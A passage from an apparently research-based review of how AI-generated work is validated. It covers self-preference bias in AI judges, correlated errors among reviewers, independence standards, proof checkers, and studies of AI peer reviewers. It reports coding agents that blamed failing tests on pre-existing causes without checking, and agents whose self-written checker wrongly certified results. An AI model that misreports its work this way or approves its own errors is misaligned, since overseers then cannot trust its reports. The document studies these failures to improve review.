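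That last result is less certain than the first. One model, Gemma-4, had a difference of 26 points, while the other five averaged about 3. If the preference is measured as an odds ratio instead, no single model shows a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and four of the six lean slightly the other way. The choice of scale matters because the models already accepted most correct answers, which left less room for extra preference. The study is strong evidence that these models pass their own errors more readily than other models' errors, but much weaker evidence that this goes beyond a general leniency toward their own work.

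Either way, the lenient verdicts did harm when the researchers used them as feedback. Over five rounds, each model answered, judged its answer and revised it based on its verdict, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Earlier research that Song summarises also found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse.

### Separating bias from real quality

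Many earlier studies measured self-preference more simply, by comparing the scores a model gives its own answers with those it gives a rival's. A model that rates its own answers higher may be biased, or its answers may be better.

Outside judgements of quality can separate a judge's bias toward its own answers from a real difference in quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the probability that a judge prefers its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the real difference in quality, b is the judge's bias toward itself, and σ converts any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would prefer the answer with probability σ(δ), so subtracting this from the judge's own figure leaves the part that bias caused. In one of their comparisons, the model Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of a Llama model 52.3% of the time, the Llama model preferred Qwen's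 answers 50.0% of the time, and the outside judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen therefore slightly underrated its own answers, although a comparison with the Llama model's judgements alone would suggest a slight bias in its own favour.

This works only if the outside judgements are right. Chen and colleagues took theirs from three other models, which agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons. An answer key or a program that checks the result is better where one exists.

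Even with perfect labels, self-preference can be confused with guessing. A judge is most likely to have answered wrongly when the question is hard for it, and on a hard question it may also be guessing when it votes. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how strongly the judge still voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measured the vote again.

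When they reproduced four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half the results lost statistical significance. On one set of mathematics problems, a small Llama model gave 31% of its vote to its own wrong answers, compared with about 36% to other models' wrong answers. Some larger models still preferred their own answers by more than the control. Qwen2.5-72B exceeded it by 20 points on the same problems, though it had only 20 wrong answers to test.

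This is a serious objection to the claim that models favour their own answers, but a less serious one to the argument against self-approval. Jin's experiment already includes a similar control, since it compares a model's own wrong answers with wrong answers from other models. To find out whether a judge favours itself, researchers should keep the judge the same and change who wrote the wrong answer, as Roytburg and colleagues did, whereas a team choosing a reviewer needs to keep the wrong answer the same and change the reviewer. A model that guesses on hard questions isn't biased toward itself, but it is badly placed to approve its answer to a question it has just got wrong, and an independent reviewer that can answer the question will catch more errors.

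Another experiment, reported in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026), found no sign of self-preference. It used instructions that a program can check, such as "write in capital letters". The researchers collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction, each with an edit that the program confirmed would fix it. The model that had written the draft accepted or rejected the edit within its original conversation, and a different model judged the same edit in a new conversation. The models came from four families and were all of medium strength.

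The models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to their own drafts, compared with 20.4% for outside models. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so it could be chance, but the interval suggests that models do not reject valid edits to their own drafts much more often than outsiders do. However, the outsiders are a poor baseline because their rejection rate ranged from 9% to 44% depending on which models were judging, while the rate for models judging edits to their own drafts stayed between 14% and 18%.

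The task was also easier than review, because someone else had already found the fault and written the correction, and the model only had to agree. A producer that readily accepts a correction may still be unable to find the error alone. The result is encouraging for a gate where an outsider reports faults and the producer repairs them, but it is not evidence that the producer can replace the outsider.

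Being told who wrote a text also changes how a reviewer scores it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges scored text higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Without labels, the judges' preference for their own text disappeared once the researchers excluded two judges that were poor at telling good text from bad. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) similarly found that models rate their earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. Hiding the author is therefore an easy improvement, but probably not a complete one, because Jin's models did not know who had written the answers either.

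### Self-review by stronger models

Most of the models in these experiments were small or old. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten recent ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as reviewers of finished code. For each model, they paired 109 faulty programs it had written with correct ones it had written for the same requests. All ten models then reviewed every program without being told which model had written it.

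| Reviewer | Own faulty code accepted | Other models' faulty code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT models | 68% to 82% | 37% to 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

For the other four, any difference was within 5 points and could be chance. They accepted nearly all faulty code, whoever wrote it.

The GPT models were also lenient toward their own correct code. They rejected 14% to 34% of it, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct code. They applied a more lenient threshold to their own work, but could hardly tell correct code from incorrect code in either case. This leniency may arise because each model compares the code with its own reading of the request, so code based on the same reading would pass whether or not that reading was right. Cuadron and Gupta did not test this explanation.

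Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a reviewer improves accuracy in a system that keeps trying until the reviewer accepts an answer. Their "verifier gain" is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and the reviewer accepts 90% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. About 66% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 6 points. If the reviewer accepts only 40% of the wrong answers, the gain is 17 points.

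Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, review helped least when a model checked itself and most when the reviewer came from a different family of models. Models that were better at solving problems also tended to accept more of their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because newer models already check their work while they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. If so, the errors that reach a formal self-review are ones the model already missed in an informal check. Growing overconfidence could also explain the pattern. In either case, another approval from the same model adds little.

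### Tests that the producer wrote

A model that writes a test also chooses the expected result, so testing can still be a form of self-approval. This is true even though a test is a program that passes or fails the same way whoever runs it.

Suppose the brief for a billing program grants a discount on orders over £100, and the model interprets this as £100 or more. It writes code that discounts an order of exactly £100, then a test that checks for the discount, and the code passes. It will also pass tests for orders of £50 and £150. A tester who had read the brief correctly would write a test that checks for the full price at £100, and the code would fail it.

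In Wang and colleagues' study, agents' own tests barely predicted whether their work would pass the hidden tests. The agents' tests were passing at the end of 74% of the stages, but only 53% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50% of all stages. When an agent's last test failed, the stage still passed the hidden tests 45% of the time. If a failing self-test counts as a flag, these figures imply a catch rate of about 15% and a false-alarm rate of about 13%, or a d′ of roughly 0.1.

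In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its change or had existed before it. The agent had run the test on the original code to confirm this in only 23 of those stages.

These figures cover only the final test result, which makes self-written tests look less useful than they are. An agent may have fixed many errors after earlier failures, leaving mostly those that its tests could not detect. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes the same process in a system that improves its code and tests together. Most of the system's failures were programs that passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones, because the code and tests had become consistent with each other while both omitted something the task required.

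Writing more tests may not help much. Even when the agent's tests covered every requirement, only 55% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42% when coverage was partial. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports an experiment in which telling agents to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to the outcome.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the producer's own reading of the brief helps it correct its work. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote a version of make, a tool that builds other software. It passed all the tests the agents had written, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features that took about another week to implement and debug. Cuadron and Gupta tested agents on projects of 20 successive requests. When a request failed verification, they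 told the agent so once and let it try a repair, which raised the share of projects completed from 51% to 59%. Starting a new conversation without that message did not help.

### What can count as approval

Self-review is useful when it finds something that others can confirm. *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) reports that an AI system's tests appeared to expose 167 faults in six software projects, and people confirmed 154 of them as real bugs. The system was testing existing projects, not its own code, so these figures don't measure how well self-review catches bugs. But they show why a failing test deserves attention whoever wrote it, since anyone can run it and look at the result.

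A more specific question can also improve a model's review of its own work. In a procedure designed by Jin and colleagues, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, then turns any disagreement into a narrow question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on. It answers the narrow question in a new conversation without seeing either original answer, and a final step checks which original answer the observation supports. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted from about 73% to 40%, but it also raised the share of correct answers rejected from about 16% to 38%, so much of the improvement came from rejecting more answers overall. That may be acceptable in a first pass, where a rejected answer is only reviewed again.

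The producer's acceptance of its own work still can't replace someone else's. If a model finds no fault in its work, that is little evidence that the work has none, even if the model reviews it in a new conversation. The same is true if the work passes tests that the model wrote. A second agent's approval is also doubtful if the agent read the producer's reasoning before forming its own view. It doesn't matter who runs an exact check, provided that someone other than the producer set the expected result and the producer can't change it.

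The person who commissioned the work is a harder case. They are best placed to notice that the model has misread the request, and they can refuse work they asked for. In Zhu's economics experiment, the people at the gates approved each research question and later seem to have turned down some of the resulting studies. But if the request itself was mistaken, the commissioner brings that mistake to the review. Their approval can reasonably settle whether the output is what they wanted, but another reviewer needs to check that it is correct when an error would have serious consequences.

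A first pass by the producer can do harm if it makes the reviewer less careful. In the earlier example with 50 wrong outputs in 1,000, a reviewer who catches 60% lets 20 through. If the producer first finds and fixes 15 of the 50, the same reviewer lets only 14 of the remaining 35 through. But if the reviewer relaxes because the work has already been checked, and the catch rate falls to 43%, 20 errors get through again. If the rate falls any further, more errors get through than with no self-review. The catch rate might fall even if the reviewer stays careful, because the producer will have removed the errors that were easiest to find. It is probably safer not to tell the reviewer that the producer found the work correct.

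## What makes a reviewer independent

If the producer can't approve its own work, someone else has to, but a separate reviewer is not necessarily independent. Reviewers can be independent in three senses. They have independence of authority if they can reject the work without suffering for it. They have independence of information if they judge the work from the source material instead of the producer's account of it. They have independence of error if they don't tend to make mistakes on the same items as the producer or the other reviewers.

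A reviewer can have one of these and lack the others. Suppose an AI model summarises a clinical trial for a hospital committee that chooses which drugs to buy. The model treats a statistically significant benefit as a large one, so its summary recommends the drug and leaves out how small the benefit was.

| Reviewer | Can refuse the summary | Reads the trial report | Tends to make different errors |
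|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's chair, who also confuses significance with size | Yes | No | No |
| The same model in a new conversation, which can only advise | No | Yes | No |
| An outside statistician, who can only advise | No | No | Yes |

Any of these reviewers could let the error through. The chair could refuse the summary but sees nothing wrong with it. The model finds the size of the benefit in the trial report and misreads it again. The statistician suspects a problem but can't confirm it or stop the purchase.

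The three senses of independence are connected, because a reviewer who relies on the producer's account will miss whatever it hides. Reading the source material removes that cause of shared errors, but the reviewer and producer may still share a misconception. A team can test each sense separately by having the reviewer refuse a piece of work to see whether the refusal holds, planting an error that only the source material reveals, and comparing which planted errors each reviewer misses.

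### Independence in IEEE 1012

Organisations that build critical software, such as NASA and the US military, often have a separate team check the developers' work. In the 2004 edition of its standard on the subject, IEEE 1012, the engineering association IEEE (2005) defines three kinds of independence for such teams. NASA names the same three in its software engineering handbook. (The current edition of the standard is IEEE (2025).)

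| Kind | What the 2004 edition describes | Sense it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | People who did not develop the software form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools, or test any they share with the developers. | Information |
| Managerial | A separate organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and reports without the developers' approval. | Authority |
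| Financial | Someone outside the development organisation controls the team's budget. | Authority |

These definitions are guidance, not requirements, but the standard notes that regulations generally demand all three kinds where a software error could cost lives.

Managerial and financial independence protect a reviewer's authority, but they do not give the reviewer the power to stop the work. The review team must be free to report its findings to the programme's managers, who then decide what to do. At a validation gate, the reviewer must also be able to stop the work by refusing to approve it.

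A reviewer can have one kind of independence without another. In the early 1990s, an office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that helped to check Space Shuttle software reported to the centre's director, not to the Shuttle programme. But part of its money for this work came from the programme, according to the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*. The office had managerial independence, but the programme could have cut that funding if its managers disliked the office's findings.

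However, the US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them. IEEE therefore describes several looser arrangements, including checks by colleagues in the same company, who already know the system. It warns that these colleagues may share the assumptions that led the developers to miss an error, that their peers may press them to be lenient, and that managers may divert their budget when development runs into trouble.

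The 2004 standard has no measure of independence of error. According to the standard, a fresh viewpoint should help the team notice subtle errors. For reused software, it suggests comparing the program with a separately built prototype. An error in the prototype could hide a similar one in the program, but the standard says this should be unlikely if the two come from independent sources. However, experiments, including one from 1986, have found that shared errors are much more common than independence would predict.

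### When two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong outputs, and the gate stops an output if either of them flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If their errors are correlated, both miss

m² + r·m(1 − m),

where m is the miss rate of each reviewer and r is the correlation between their misses. At r = 0 they miss errors independently, and at r = 1 they miss exactly the same ones. At r = 0.44, a correlation measured among AI judges in an experiment described below, the joint miss rate is 0.09 + 0.44 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 18%.

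Out of 100 wrong outputs, one reviewer misses 30. Two reviewers together miss 18, twice as many as two independent reviewers would. The second reviewer catches 70% of all errors but only about 39% of those the first one missed. A reviewer's overall catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how much that reviewer would improve a gate that already has another reviewer.

The same formula applies to false alarms. If each of two reviewers wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs, together they flag 19% when their errors are independent and about 15% when r = 0.44. Reviewers with correlated errors catch fewer mistakes together, but they also waste less of the producer's time on false alarms.

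Two reviewers can also catch more errors together than two independent reviewers would. If one tends to catch what the other misses, r is negative, and at about −0.43 no error gets past both. Reviewers with different specialities, such as one who knows the law and one who knows the accounts, may come closer to this than two generalists.

A team can estimate r by giving both reviewers the same planted errors and counting how many they both miss. With 100 planted errors, 18 joint misses instead of 9 would be unlikely to happen by chance. With 20, the same rates would give about 4 instead of 2, which could easily happen by chance.

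For larger groups, a common summary is the effective number of reviewers,

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the actual number and r is the average correlation between pairs. The formula comes from survey sampling. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so a survey of 1,000 people from 300 households is less precise than a survey of 1,000 unrelated people. The formula gives the number of unrelated people who would provide the same precision. By this measure, two reviewers with a correlation of 0.44 count as 1.4. However many reviewers a team adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, or about 2.3, unless the average correlation falls.

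### Nine AI judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators.

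The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives an effective number of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). The effective numbers on two other sets of language problems were 2.35 and 2.48. Kohli also used RewardBench, a test in which models choose the better of two answers. The correlation on that test was 0.44, and the effective number was 1.99.

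A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

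Some sentence pairs are hard or ambiguous, so even unrelated judges would tend to get the same ones wrong. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and found that it explained about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer division of the items. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number was only 2.67. But the pairs that divide people may not be the ones hard for models, so difficulty could explain more of the shortfall than these estimates suggest.

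Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46.

Kohli also estimates that people's errors overlap less, with ten annotators equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This comparison favours people, because the human majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most annotators shared would have counted as correct.

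#### What the effective number leaves out

An effective number of two doesn't mean that any two of the models could replace all nine. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it doesn't determine how often all nine miss the same error. For example, nine reviewers who each miss 30% of errors, with a correlation of 0.44 between every pair, have an effective number of two. If they all succeed or fail together on 44% of the errors and act independently on the rest, all nine miss about 13%. If the errors range smoothly from easy to hard (following a beta distribution), all nine miss about 5%. Nine independent reviewers would all miss about 0.002%.

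The effective number also doesn't measure how accurate the reviewers are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of AI judges on the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right about 92% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which gave the panel an effective number of only 1.41. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones had an effective number of 3.83. Yet the majority vote of the three leading models was more accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel.

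The small models' errors had little correlation with the leading models' errors (0.07), but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that two of the six leading models would both be wrong on about 5.5% of the pairs, compared with about 4.8% for a leading model and a small one. But a leading model and a small one would disagree on about 35% of the pairs, compared with 11% for two leading models, and someone would have to settle each disagreement. A weak reviewer with unusual errors may therefore add more work than its extra protection justifies.

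In both studies, models chose a label or the better of two answers, which is easier to score than finding errors in finished work. A correlation of 0.44 is a plausible assumption for AI reviewers at a gate, but nobody measured it there.

### Programs that failed together

People who work separately can also make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested a technique in which several programmers separately write the same program and the system adopts the output that most of the programs produce. Airbus used a simpler form for the flaps and slats of its A310. Two separately written programs ran side by side, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Each program in effect reviews the other, but the check misses a mistake that both make.

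Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They had instructions not to discuss the work with one another. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

Twenty-three of the programs each succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed on each of two tests.

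About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults involved students from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them, and Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused them.

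They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Alternatively, testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily, so common ones are more likely to remain. If the second explanation is right, correlated errors are a particular problem for the last gate in a workflow, because earlier checks will have removed many of the errors that only one reviewer would miss.

The 1,255 cases may overstate how often a comparison of two programs would miss an error. Knight and Leveson counted every test on which two programs were wrong, even if their wrong outputs differed. A comparison would have flagged the outputs that differed.

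Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents that used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Forty-eight of their programs passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common shared mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs had some failures, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

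Voting still helped, with groups of three programs failing 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. When two programs in a group made the same mistake, the group's answer was wrong too, and some groups still failed 419 times.

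### Proof checkers

A reviewer that works differently from the producer is less likely to share its errors. The clearest example is a proof checker such as Lean, which rejects a false step even if it looks convincing to a model or a mathematician.

Human reviewers can miss errors in proofs for a long time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites the generalised quantum Stein's lemma, which researchers used widely for 13 years before anyone found a gap in its proof. It also describes the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which referees couldn't certify after years of work and which a machine later had to check. AI companies now use proof checkers on their models' work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had proved a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, and a formal version of the proof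 passed the proof checker Lean.

As Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, a proof that passes Lean without assuming anything unproved is valid even if no person reads it. The only open question is whether the formal statement, including its definitions, matches what people intended.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, and that the proof checker Lean had checked the proof. The Navier–Stokes problem has several versions. OpenAI's proof covers those in which an outside force drives the fluid, but people usually mean a version without one. Lean would accept a valid proof of any version, so a mathematician has to confirm which version the formal statement expresses and that it does so correctly.

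Checking the formal statement is still much less work than checking every step of a 166-page report, but the person who does it needs to be independent in the ordinary senses. If the model that wrote the proof also wrote the formal statement, both may contain the same misreading of the problem, just as the tests for the billing program repeated the mistake in its code.

The producer shouldn't write the checker either. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built a system that calculated bounds on the best possible solution to optimisation problems, and they also wrote the program that checked the evidence for each bound. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. In a later audit, an agent found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected, and only 188 of the bounds passed a recheck. None of the rejected bounds turned out to be false, but the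 evidence had not justified them. Lean avoids this risk because the model that writes the proof did not write Lean.

### What automated tests pass and people reject

Most work can't be reduced to a formal statement, so teams often combine automated tests with human judgement. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much the two differ on the same work. It recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, of which 265 had passed the automated tests in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which changes were AI-written.

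The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes. Some of the rejections probably reflect disagreement between maintainers, or standards that have risen since the original merge. To allow for this, METR divided the acceptance rates for AI-written changes by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. As a share of all the tasks the models attempted, the adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

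The tests were much more reliable at rejecting changes than at approving them. The maintainers also looked at 31 changes, covering 27 reported problems, that had failed the tests. METR found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid change. A team could therefore block changes automatically when they fail tests of this kind, but it shouldn't approve them automatically when they pass.

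The maintainers rejected some of the changes because they didn't fix the problem or because they broke other code. The tests missed these faults, which shows that people and tests don't fail on all the same items. The maintainers rejected other changes for poor code quality, such as ignoring a project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to measure. In those cases the human review added a second criterion, which is also useful, though a team could get some of the same benefit by writing the conventions into an automated check.

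The exact size of the gap may not apply to current models, since the newest one in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents also had only one attempt at each change, whereas a human programmer could have revised it after the maintainer's comments. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' normal automated checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. That may have made the maintainers more lenient than usual.

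## AI systems as reviewers

Some changes that METR's maintainers rejected had faults that the tests weren't designed to find, such as code that ignored a project's conventions. An AI reviewer can look for these faults because it doesn't need an exact rule, and it can read every change as soon as it arrives. How much it catches depends on the model, what it receives, what it can look up or run, and whether it does so.

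### How an AI reviewer reaches a verdict

At minimum, a code reviewer receives the diff, the list of lines that a pull request adds and removes. Reviewing only the diff is quick but can miss the effects of a change on the rest of the program. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI let it search the whole code base and run code.

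A reviewer also needs to know what the change is for. In a course example from Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, an insurance program requests fresh data every time it displays a panel. The written plan requires the program to store the data, because the system that supplies it allows only 50 requests a second. The AI reviewer found the fault only because it had also read the plan. Other context is harder to supply. In a talk called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that OpenAI's reviewer often doesn't know what the developers intended and has to guess.

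An AI reviewer first lists possible faults, and the system then turns that list into a verdict. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses several specialist agents to review code and a coordinator to remove duplicate findings and judge how serious each problem is. The system approves clean code and blocks changes with serious faults.

Someone also has to decide how sure the reviewer must be before it reports a fault. Trębacz and colleagues want findings that maximise

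P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A finding is then worth reporting if it is at least 21% likely to be correct. If a false alarm blocks the merge and wastes an hour instead of 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 54%. But if nobody else will look at the change and catching the bug saves ten hours, the threshold falls to about 10%, even if a false alarm still wastes an hour.

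OpenAI let its AI reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that raises too many. That is sensible for a reviewer that gives advice, but it may let too many bugs through a gate that relies on the AI alone.

### Planted errors in research papers

Some of the best evidence on what AI reviewers miss comes from tests on research papers. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 kinds of error. The first set was too easy for the models, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting text instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, Litvak deleted the sentence that explained how the main measure was calculated.

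| System | Errors caught out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial service | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial service | 30 | 125 | subscription |
| All eleven systems together | 93 | 3,641 | – |

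Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but adding different models did. Even so, all eleven systems missed the same seven out of 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, fewer than one in a thousand would have gone undetected.

All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of the study's preregistration and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the one that gave the result they wanted. No system pointed out that this information was missing. Litvak also cites a test in which models had difficulty identifying deleted passages even when given both versions of the document.

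The benchmark did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper to catch about seven planted errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. Some probably were, since the original papers may have had faults of their own. Pooling all the systems' comments catches the most errors, but someone would have to sort through about 364 per paper, many of them duplicates. An AI model matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked the errors and the matches, so small differences between systems mean little.

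Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They also gave the AI reviewers copies without the planted errors, to check for false alarms. The errors, which ranged from subtle to blatant, were misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the paper.

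The table shows the share of errors caught by five of the twelve systems, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies. The long prompt was 978 lines of reviewing instructions, and the short one was one sentence asking for a referee's report.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
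| Skepthical | 47%, 53% | 80%, 91% | 74%, 78% | 82%, 84% | 71%, 77% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18%, 58% | 80%, 91% | 76%, 91% | 73%, 84% | 61%, 81% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27%, 60% | 91%, 87% | 71%, 71% | 56%, 76% | 61%, 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4%, 0% | 13%, 4% | 2%, 11% | 27%, 29% | 12%, 11% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0%, 0% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% | 4%, 4% | 1%, 2% |

With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini caught 11.9%. The gap between the best and worst of these three was about 50 percentage points in both fields. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, missed nearly all the errors even in its own field. An organisation that knows only that an AI reviews its work therefore knows very little about what share of errors the review will catch.

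Instructions mattered almost as much as the model. The long prompt raised Gemini's catch rate by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning, and Claude Code's by 32 and 39. Claude Code can run programs and had the same tools both times, but on the astrophysics papers it wrote 21 scripts to check results with the long prompt and none with the short one.

Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did so in astrophysics, even with the long prompt. Skepthical's software requires this step, which probably explains why it caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics and Claude Code caught only 27%. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training had already covered that literature.

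On the clean copies, fewer than 10% of most systems' flags were clearly false. This percentage is a share of all flags, whereas the false-alarm rate is a share of correct outputs. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven each, and 2.8% of them were clearly false. Real papers contain faults, so a gate that refused any paper with a flag would probably have refused most of these papers. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI models also made most of the judgements about whether flags were false, and a person checked the scoring of planted errors for only one paper.

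### Scientists compare AI and human reviews

A good review also has to pick out what matters. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours in total rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human criticisms came from the journals' own reviews, and the others came from three AI agents that could read the authors' code and search the web.

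| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79% | 36% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but its correct criticisms were more likely to be important. It scored significantly higher than the best human on the combined measure (p = 0.009), while the other two models scored about the same as the best human.

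The comparison may favour the AI reviewers, because Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper. This made them choose their most important points, while humans could add as many minor ones as they liked, although the researchers regard the limit as a stricter test for the AI. The top-rated humans received 544 ratings of "correct, significant and well supported", about twice as many as GPT-5.2's 259. An author would probably learn more from the best human review, even though each of GPT-5.2's comments was more likely to be useful. The AI reviews also had a distinctive layout, so the scientists could probably recognise them. Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

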